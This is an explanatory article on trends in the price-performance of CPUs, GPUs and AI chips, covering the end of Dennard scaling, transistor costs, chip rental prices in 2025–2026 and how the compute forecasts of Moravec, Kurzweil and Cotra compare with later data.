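The paper gives yearly declines as base-10 logarithms but labels them as percentages. Its "19.5 percent" is a fall of 0.195 orders of magnitude, which is a 36 percent fall in cost. The logarithm in the GPU equation has no stated base, but a second regression in base 10 gives almost the same rates.

| Hardware | Period | Fall in cost (orders of magnitude per year) | Yearly rise in price-performance | Doubling time (years) |
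|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPUs, mean of four benchmarks | 2000–2005 | 0.195 | 57% | 1.5 |
| CPUs, mean of four benchmarks | 2005–2015 | 0.090 | 23% | 3.4 |
| CPUs, mean of four benchmarks | 2015–2022 | 0.014 | 3% | 21 |
| GPUs, 32-bit peak speed | 2006–2015 | 0.142 | 39% | 2.1 |
| GPUs, 32-bit peak speed | 2015–2022 | 0.081 | 21% | 3.7 |

The CPU figure for 2015–2022 depends heavily on one benchmark. The cost of computation rose by 15 percent a year when measured by floating-point speed scores. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and other heavy computing pushed up the price of suitable machines, and that shortages after 2020 may have raised it further. Without the floating-point speed benchmark, average price-performance grew by about 9 percent a year, doubling every 7.7 years. It grew by 10 to 12 percent a year on the two rate benchmarks, which give more credit for multiple processors.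 All these figures come mostly from high-end servers because those are the machines companies usually submit to SPEC.

The timing of the slowdown is uncertain. The working paper dates it to the mid-2010s "but not earlier", although its results show that growth more than halved after 2005. The journal version, *21st century progress in computing*, dates it to 2010. Coyle and Hampton chose 2005 because chip design changed around then, and 2015 to space the periods roughly evenly, so neither date was derived from the data.

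They also found that CPU costs fell much faster than an official chip index until 2015, but this comparison cannot settle the dispute over Intel's prices because the index covers "other semiconductor devices" and parts. That index fell by only about 6 percent a year from 2000 to 2005, while the official microprocessor index fell by almost half each year.

To combine CPUs and GPUs in one index, Coyle and Hampton needed to know how much of each people used. No such data existed, so they tried three assumptions. If GPUs had 1 percent of the weight in 2006 and that share grew by 10 percent a year, combined price-performance rose by only 4 percent a year from 2015 to 2022. If the share grew by 30 percent a year, so that GPUs reached half the total, it rose by 21 percent a year. Weights based on the world's top 500 supercomputers gave 15 percent. The doubling time could therefore be from 3.6 to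 16 years, depending on the assumed weights. The fastest combined index improves slightly faster than GPUs alone, because shifting weight from the more expensive hardware to the cheaper lowers the average cost.

Hampton (2023), in *The cost of computing and the productivity puzzle*, estimates that the cost of computation has fallen by a factor of about 100 to 300 since 2000, depending on these weights.

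Coyle and Hampton also tracked Amazon's posted hourly prices in the UK for two common sizes of cloud server. Adjusted for inflation and performance, these prices fell by more than 90 percent in about a decade, so a pound bought at least twice as much roughly every three years. The steepest fall came around late 2013, when new competitors entered the market, and the decline slowed after the mid-2010s. In a separate index of US software prices that they cite, the prices businesses paid for cloud services had been roughly flat in recent years.

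### The end of Dennard scaling

Chipmakers improve their factories in steps called technology nodes. Traditionally, each node shortened the smallest features on a chip by about 30 percent, which halved the area of a transistor (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5). Under Dennard scaling, the smaller transistor also switched about 40 percent faster and used half the power. A chip of the same size could therefore hold twice as many transistors and run them faster without producing more heat.

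This stopped working around 2004. Engineers could no longer lower the voltage enough with each step, and higher clock rates took disproportionately more power, so chips became too hot to cool affordably. Makers stopped raising clock rates and used the additional transistors to put several processors, or cores, on each chip.

More cores help only if a program can divide its work among them. Amdahl's law gives the limit. If a share p of the work can run in parallel on n cores, then:

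speedup = 1 / [(1 − p) + p / n]

If 90 percent of a program's work can run in parallel, eight cores can run it 4.7 times as fast as one core, and no number of cores can run it more than ten times as fast. Graphics and AI involve many similar calculations that can run side by side, so GPUs benefit more from added transistors than CPUs running ordinary software do.

In *A Model of Technological Progress in the Microprocessor Industry*, Pillai traces the slowdown in CPU performance to this change of design. He found that performance grew 28 percent a year in 1971–1989, 50 percent in 1990–2000 and 23 percent in 2001–2008. After 2000, equipment makers still provided tools for smaller transistors at a fast pace, but processor makers got less additional performance from them.

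### What a transistor costs

The cost of making a transistor is the cost of processing each unit area of silicon multiplied by the area the transistor occupies. Flamm's long-run estimate is that this cost falls by 20 to 30 percent a year. He assumes that the processing cost per unit area stays constant while the area of a transistor halves every three years, or every two from the mid-1990s.

Each new node needs more complex manufacturing, which raises the processing cost. For decades chipmakers offset much of this increase by moving to larger wafers, which yield more chips at a time. The last such move came around 2002. The industry planned another for about 2012, but it did not happen.

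According to figures that Intel gave investors in 2015, which Flamm analyzed, the cost of processing a square millimeter of silicon rose 2.5-fold between 2002 and 2014, while the area per transistor shrank to about a twenty-fifth of its 2002 size. The cost per transistor therefore fell by 89 percent, or about 17 percent a year. Flamm is cautious about these figures because the reported area shrinks by exactly the same percentage at five nodes in a row, which suggests that Intel used a trend instead of actual averages.

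From about 2012, however, Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom, which design chips but pay other companies to make them, complained that their costs per transistor were falling more slowly or had stopped falling. The price they paid for a wafer was rising about as fast as the number of transistors on it. A Samsung manager said in 2015 that the cost per transistor had risen at the company's latest node. Nvidia and AMD skipped one node for their graphics chips and waited five years, until 2016, to move to the next.

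The two sides disagree partly because they count different costs. Intel's figures cover manufacturing, while a customer also pays to design the chip and to make the masks that print its pattern. One estimate that Flamm cites puts the cost of designing an advanced chip at under $30 million in 2004, $170 million in 2010 and $270 million in 2014. Spread over a million chips, $270 million adds $270 to the cost of each one, compared with $2.70 over 100 million chips. A new node could therefore lower costs for a maker with very high sales and raise them for a smaller one.

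The time between nodes also grew. Intel introduced a new node roughly every two years until 2014, but the next one took about five. Even if each node had still saved as much as before, the yearly saving would have been much smaller.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Moore's law relates progress to time, while Wright's law relates it to experience. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright observed that the cost of an airplane fell by a constant percentage each time the total number built doubled. With Q for cumulative production, cost follows:

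cost = A × Q^(−b)

If cumulative production Q grows exponentially at rate g, then Q is proportional to e^(gt), and cost is proportional to e^(−bgt). Cost therefore falls exponentially over time, as an extrapolation of Moore's law would also predict. As long as production grows at a constant rate, cost data cannot show which law is right.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested several such formulas in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). For each of 62 technologies, they fitted the formulas to its early cost data and compared the forecasts with later costs. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was close behind. Production of most of the technologies had grown roughly exponentially, so the two formulas made nearly the same predictions.

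Better forecasts would not prove that production lowers costs, because lower costs also increase sales. In computing, sales do help lower costs, by paying for research and new factories. Flamm points out that cheaper computers also made the next generation of chips cheaper to design. Neither formula includes deliberate coordination, which he credits for the faster pace of the mid-1990s. The time between nodes fell from three years to two after a US research consortium sponsored a shared plan for developing the necessary equipment.

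Wright's law and Moore's law make different predictions when the growth rate of production changes. Suppose cumulative production has doubled every year and each doubling has cut costs by 30 percent. If yearly output then stops growing, the next doubling of cumulative production takes two years and the one after that takes four. Wright's law predicts a 30 percent fall in cost over the first two years and another 30 percent over the following four, while Moore's law still predicts a 30 percent fall every year. After six years, cost is 49 percent of its starting level under Wright's law and 12 percent under Moore's. If output surged instead, Wright's law would predict the faster decline.

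## Prices of AI chips, and how earlier forecasts turned out

The price-performance of GPUs and other AI chips has grown faster than that of CPUs, but estimates of how much faster vary widely.

### GPU prices up to 2021

AI Impacts (2017) checked whether computation was still getting ten times cheaper every four years, as it had over the previous quarter century. By then, GPUs were the cheapest source of computation. Their launch prices and peak 32-bit speeds, mostly taken from Wikipedia, suggested that the best performance per dollar had improved by between threefold in eight years and tenfold in ten. At those rates, a tenfold improvement takes 10 to 16 years, and a doubling takes 3.0 to 4.8 years.

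A second source gave a similar result. Passmark, which collects benchmark scores, lists the GPUs that offer the most performance for their current price. AI Impacts recovered old versions of the list from a web archive and tracked the 95th percentile of the top 50, because the very best entries looked like errors. Performance per dollar on this measure doubled every 3.7 years. Neither source showed growth slowing between 2011 and 2017.

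Grace (2017), who summarized the work, called the price and performance records "a real mess" and concluded only tentatively that progress had slowed. The researchers had checked for mistakes mainly when a result seemed unbelievable, so they warned that any remaining errors probably skewed the results toward believable answers.

Five years later, Epoch AI fitted a trend to 470 GPU models released from 2006 to 2021 and found that 32-bit speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95 percent confidence interval 2.24 to 2.72), which is a tenfold increase in about eight years. Much of the difference from AI Impacts' estimate comes from the choice of chips. AI Impacts tracked the best value on the market, while Epoch AI's main estimate covers all 470 models. When Epoch AI kept only the GPU with the most speed per dollar in each month, the doubling time rose to 2.95 years and the tenfold time to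 9.8 years, close to the lower end of AI Impacts' range. Epoch AI also had four more years of data.

For GPUs used in machine learning, the doubling time was 2.07 years. Epoch AI had prices for only 26 of these GPUs, so the interval is wide, from 1.54 to 3.13 years, and includes the figure for all GPUs. Epoch AI suspected that laboratories had moved to better GPUs over time, which would make the trend steeper even if the hardware improved no faster. It considered 2.5 years the more reliable figure.

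### What AI buyers got from 2023 to 2025

Epoch AI's 2026 estimate is an average over the AI chips sold in each quarter, weighted by spending on each. In the last quarter of 2025, two of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips, the GB200 and GB300, accounted for 79 percent of the spending Epoch AI tracked, so they largely determined that quarter's average.

This average grew 49 percent a year (90 percent confidence interval 36 to 66 percent), doubling every 1.7 years (1.4 to 2.3). But it grew only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, while most of the money went to one product line, the H100 and H200. The estimated price of those chips fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. Performance per dollar then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell.

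Three years with only one change of generation are weak evidence of a trend, and a slightly earlier or later switch would have changed the rate. However, a longer comparison gives a similar rate. By Epoch AI's figures, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but is about 200 times as fast. Performance per dollar therefore rose 37-fold over nine years, doubling every 1.7 years.

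Epoch AI adjusts for precision by multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits, but this does not always cancel the gain from using fewer bits. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, Nvidia's B300 is 3.1 times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, so its adjusted speed is about 1.6 times as high at 4 bits.

Epoch AI prices Google's and Amazon's chips near cost, while Nvidia's prices include a large profit. Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8 percent in the quarter that ended in October 2026, according to Eastmoney's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's earnings call. At that margin, selling a chip at cost would roughly quadruple the computation it offers per dollar. Google's TPU v6e offers 2.5 times as much computation per dollar as the GB300, so the difference in pricing could explain its entire advantage. The effect on the average is small because little of the spending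 went to such chips. Without the TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2, the average for the last quarter of 2025 would be about 6 percent lower.

Del Sozzo and colleagues' estimate covers a longer period and gives every model equal weight, regardless of how many were sold. Across Nvidia's data-center GPUs from 2007 to 2025, 16-bit speed per current dollar grew by 41 percent a year, doubling every 2.0 years. Adjusting for US inflation of about 2.5 percent a year raises this to roughly 44 percent, fairly close to Epoch AI's 49 percent.

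| Estimate | Chips | Period | Speed measure | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Best value on sale | About 2007–2017 | 32-bit peak | 3.0 to 4.8 |
| AI Impacts | Near-best value on sale | 2011–2017 | Passmark benchmark | 3.7 |
| Epoch AI | All GPUs | 2006–2021 | 32-bit peak | 2.5 |
| Epoch AI | Best value each month | 2006–2021 | 32-bit peak | 2.95 |
| Epoch AI | GPUs used in machine learning | 2006–2021 | 32-bit peak | 2.1 |
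| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-center GPUs | 2007–2025 | 32-bit peak, current dollars | 2.5 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-center GPUs | 2007–2025 | 16-bit peak, current dollars | 2.0 |
| Epoch AI | AI chips weighted by spending | 2023–2025 | Peak bit-operations, constant dollars | 1.7 |

All but one of these rates use peak speed, which overstates the gain for programs that move a lot of data. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, the rate at which a GPU can fetch data from memory, per dollar, grew by only 7.8 percent a year, doubling about every nine years.

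Purchase prices may also change soon, because rising costs have reportedly led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for fiscal 2028 (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*).

### Why rents rose while chips improved

Until late 2025, most people in the industry expected H100 rents to fall as Blackwell chips became available. Instead, the price of a one-year contract rose by 38 percent between October 2025 and March 2026, and rents were still high late in 2026. In mid-October, one index of actual transactions put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) reported a median advertised rate of $3.92 in November. These sources sample different providers and contracts, so the differences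 between their figures don't show a monthly trend.

On Nvidia's November earnings call, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that some customers were renewing contracts for Hopper chips, the H100's generation, at up to twice the original price. According to Eastmoney, Kress also said that rent for the newer B300 had risen by more than 60 percent since its launch. Nvidia benefits from the impression that its old chips hold their value, but independent price data also support it.

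A better chip lowers the cost of computation for someone who can buy, install and power it. In the short run the number of installed chips is nearly fixed, so rents depend on how much customers will pay. According to SemiAnalysis, demand rose faster than supply in early 2026 with the growth of image and video generation and of AI agents, which carry out long tasks and use a great deal of computation. Contract prices for some types of memory were heading for four to five times their level of a year earlier, server makers raised prices by more than their costs had risen, and some operators delayed or abandoned new data centers. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. SemiAnalysis helps to arrange rentals, so it has an interest in a busy market.

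Cheaper AI can push up the rent on chips. Kress said that the price of a token, the unit of text that AI models process, had fallen by nearly 60 percent since May. But the number of tokens passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, had grown 35-fold in a year. Any chip that can produce tokens at a profit is worth renting, even if a newer one could produce them more cheaply.

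Renting the newest chips does not always make computation cheaper. Sarı gives a median posted rate of $9.32 an hour for the B300, 2.4 times the H100's. The B300's peak 8-bit speed is 4.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, about 2.3 times the H100's roughly 2 × 10¹⁵. At these rates, a dollar buys about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations on an H100 and 1.7 × 10¹⁸ on a B300. Reserved capacity costs $3.26 an hour for the H100 and $5.02 for the B300, so the B300 provides nearly 50 percent more operations per dollar. These figures do not account for the B300's larger memory or its faster speed at 4 bits.

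Rental prices can also change quickly. In one week of November, the implied rental price of a B200 GPU rose 4.7 percent to $9.52, while that of a B300 fell 5.7 percent to $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

### Moravec's forecast for the 2020s

Several well-known forecasts about AI extrapolated the falling cost of computation. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec predicted that a $1,000 computer would match the brain's computing power in the 2020s.

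He started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because its function was well understood and robot vision programs did similar work. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS for the whole brain.

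Moravec's target had grown over time. In 1976 he argued that computers were millions of times too weak for intelligence. Large machines of the time ran at around 1 MIPS, which implies a target of a few million MIPS. In his 1988 book *Mind Children* he set the target at 10 million MIPS and expected a machine that fast to cost $1,000 by 2030. Ten years later he raised the target to 100 million MIPS but moved the date earlier, because he believed that growth had sped up. In his account, computing power had doubled every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year by the late 1990s.

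The date depends heavily on which of these rates continues. A good personal computer of 1998 ran at very roughly 1,000 MIPS, so reaching 100 million MIPS takes 16.6 doublings. Doubling every year would reach that speed in about 2015, every 18 months in about 2023, and every two years in about 2031.

Epoch AI's average for the end of 2025 was 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar. Dividing by 8 bits and multiplying by $1,000 gives:

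1.4 × 10¹² / 8 × 1,000 = 1.75 × 10¹⁴ eight-bit operations per second

Moravec's 100 million MIPS is 10¹⁴ instructions per second, so $1,000 worth of GPU reached his forecast on time. In 1998 dollars, the margin would be about twice as large. But this comparison uses the chip's peak speed at low precision and leaves out the cost of the server, memory and power needed to run it.

Moravec meant a general-purpose computer, and desktop processors are still well short of his forecast. One with 16 cores, 5 billion clock cycles per second and four instructions per cycle reaches 320,000 MIPS, about 1/300 of the 100 million MIPS required. The GPU is arguably the fairer comparison, since it is good at parallel work such as detecting edges at a million points. Neither comparison tests whether 100 million MIPS is the right figure for a brain.

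### Kurzweil's accelerating curve

Kurzweil expected the growth rate itself to keep rising. In his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he plotted 49 machines from the twentieth century and fitted this curve to the calculations per second that $1,000 would buy:

S = 10^(6.00 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

The doubling time on this curve shrinks from 4.1 years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000 and 0.9 years in 2025. The curve reaches 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2023, about when Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of a human brain. His estimate of the brain's computing power was at least a hundred times Moravec's.

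His explanation was a feedback loop in which engineers use today's computers to design better ones. Let V be computing power, W the stock of knowledge about building computers and N the resources that society devotes to the work:

- V is proportional to W, so better knowledge gives proportionally better computers.
- W grows at a rate proportional to N × V, because faster computers and more resources both speed up learning.

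If N is constant, V grows exponentially. If N grows exponentially, so does the growth rate of V, and V follows a double exponential. Kurzweil also argued that when one technology reaches its limits, another replaces it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes.

The second assumption is the weak point because it holds only if a given amount of computing and money produces as much new knowledge late in the process as it did early on. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, the extra resources may only keep growth steady. The steep rise in the cost of designing an advanced chip suggests that something like this has happened.

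Kurzweil's formula predicts 5.0 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second per $1,000 for 2025. Epoch AI's average implies 1.75 × 10¹⁴, nearly 300 times less, which the formula predicted would be reached by 2017. Adjusting the $1,000 for inflation since 2001 narrows the gap to about 160 times. Without that adjustment, even the TPU v6e, priced at Google's own cost, is more than 100 times below the prediction. The gap is also widening, because the formula's prediction now doubles every 0.9 years, while actual price-performance doubles about every 1.7 years.

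Kurzweil maintains that the long trend has continued, and his book *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) extends the chart to recent AI chips. The investor Steve Jurvetson, who has also updated the chart, argues that the trend moved from CPUs to GPUs and other specialized chips. Growth since 2000 gives some support to the claim that the trend has continued. The formula's value for 2000 is 2.5 × 10⁹ calculations per second per $1,000, and the value for 2025 is 1.75 × 10¹⁴. That is an increase by a factor of 70,000, or tenfold every 5.2 years, which is close to the average since the 1940s.

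Part of that growth comes from counting 8-bit operations at the end of the period. Converting Epoch AI's figure to 32-bit operations lengthens the time for a tenfold gain to 5.9 years. More importantly, a steady tenfold gain every five or six years is ordinary exponential growth. It supports the claim that computation keeps getting cheaper at its historical pace, but not the acceleration on which Kurzweil based his dates.

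### Cotra's assumption and the cost of training

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on "biological anchors", written while she was at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated when developers could afford to train an AI system that would transform the economy. It used comparisons with the brain and with evolution to estimate how much computation the training might need. Cotra made a more cautious assumption about price-performance, that it would double about every 2.5 years around 2025. Her reasoning, quoted by Epoch AI, was that growth would be slower than Moore's law but faster than the doubling every three to four years she saw from about 2008 to 2018.

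The report also capped the total improvement at on the order of a millionfold. With a doubling every 2.5 years, that gain would take about 50 years, so the cap mainly affects forecasts for later dates.

Epoch AI's 2022 estimate of a 2.46-year doubling time matched Cotra's rate almost exactly. The chips that AI companies bought from 2023 to 2025 improved faster, at least in peak speed. Cotra's starting estimate was also too low. Cotra explained in a 2022 update that the report had used the V100, an Nvidia GPU about to be replaced, to represent 2020, although the A100 soon offered two to three times as much computation per dollar. The update corrected this and moved the median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040, though most of that change had other causes, including a lower bar for what would count as transformative.

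The doubling time of price-performance affects how much training a developer can afford. If a budget buys C operations today and price-performance doubles every T years, the same budget buys C × 2^(t/T) operations after t years. The last column below assumes that the budget also doubles every two years.

| Doubling time of price-performance | Gain in training compute after 10 years, fixed budget | Years to a 1,000-fold gain, fixed budget | Years to a 1,000-fold gain, growing budget |
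|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 years (AI chips bought 2023–2025) | 59 times | 17 | 9 |
| 2.5 years (Cotra) | 16 times | 25 | 11 |
| 3.7 years (Passmark, 2011–2017) | 6.5 times | 37 | 13 |

The thousandfold gain arrives 20 years later at the slowest rate than at the fastest if the budget is fixed, but only about four years later if the budget grows. Forecasts of this kind depend less on chip prices when spending rises faster.

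These calculations assume that the price developers pay for computation follows the price of the hardware. Developers who rent chips can pay a different price for years at a time. Between October 2025 and March 2026, H100 contract prices rose so much that the same budget bought 28 percent less training on that chip.
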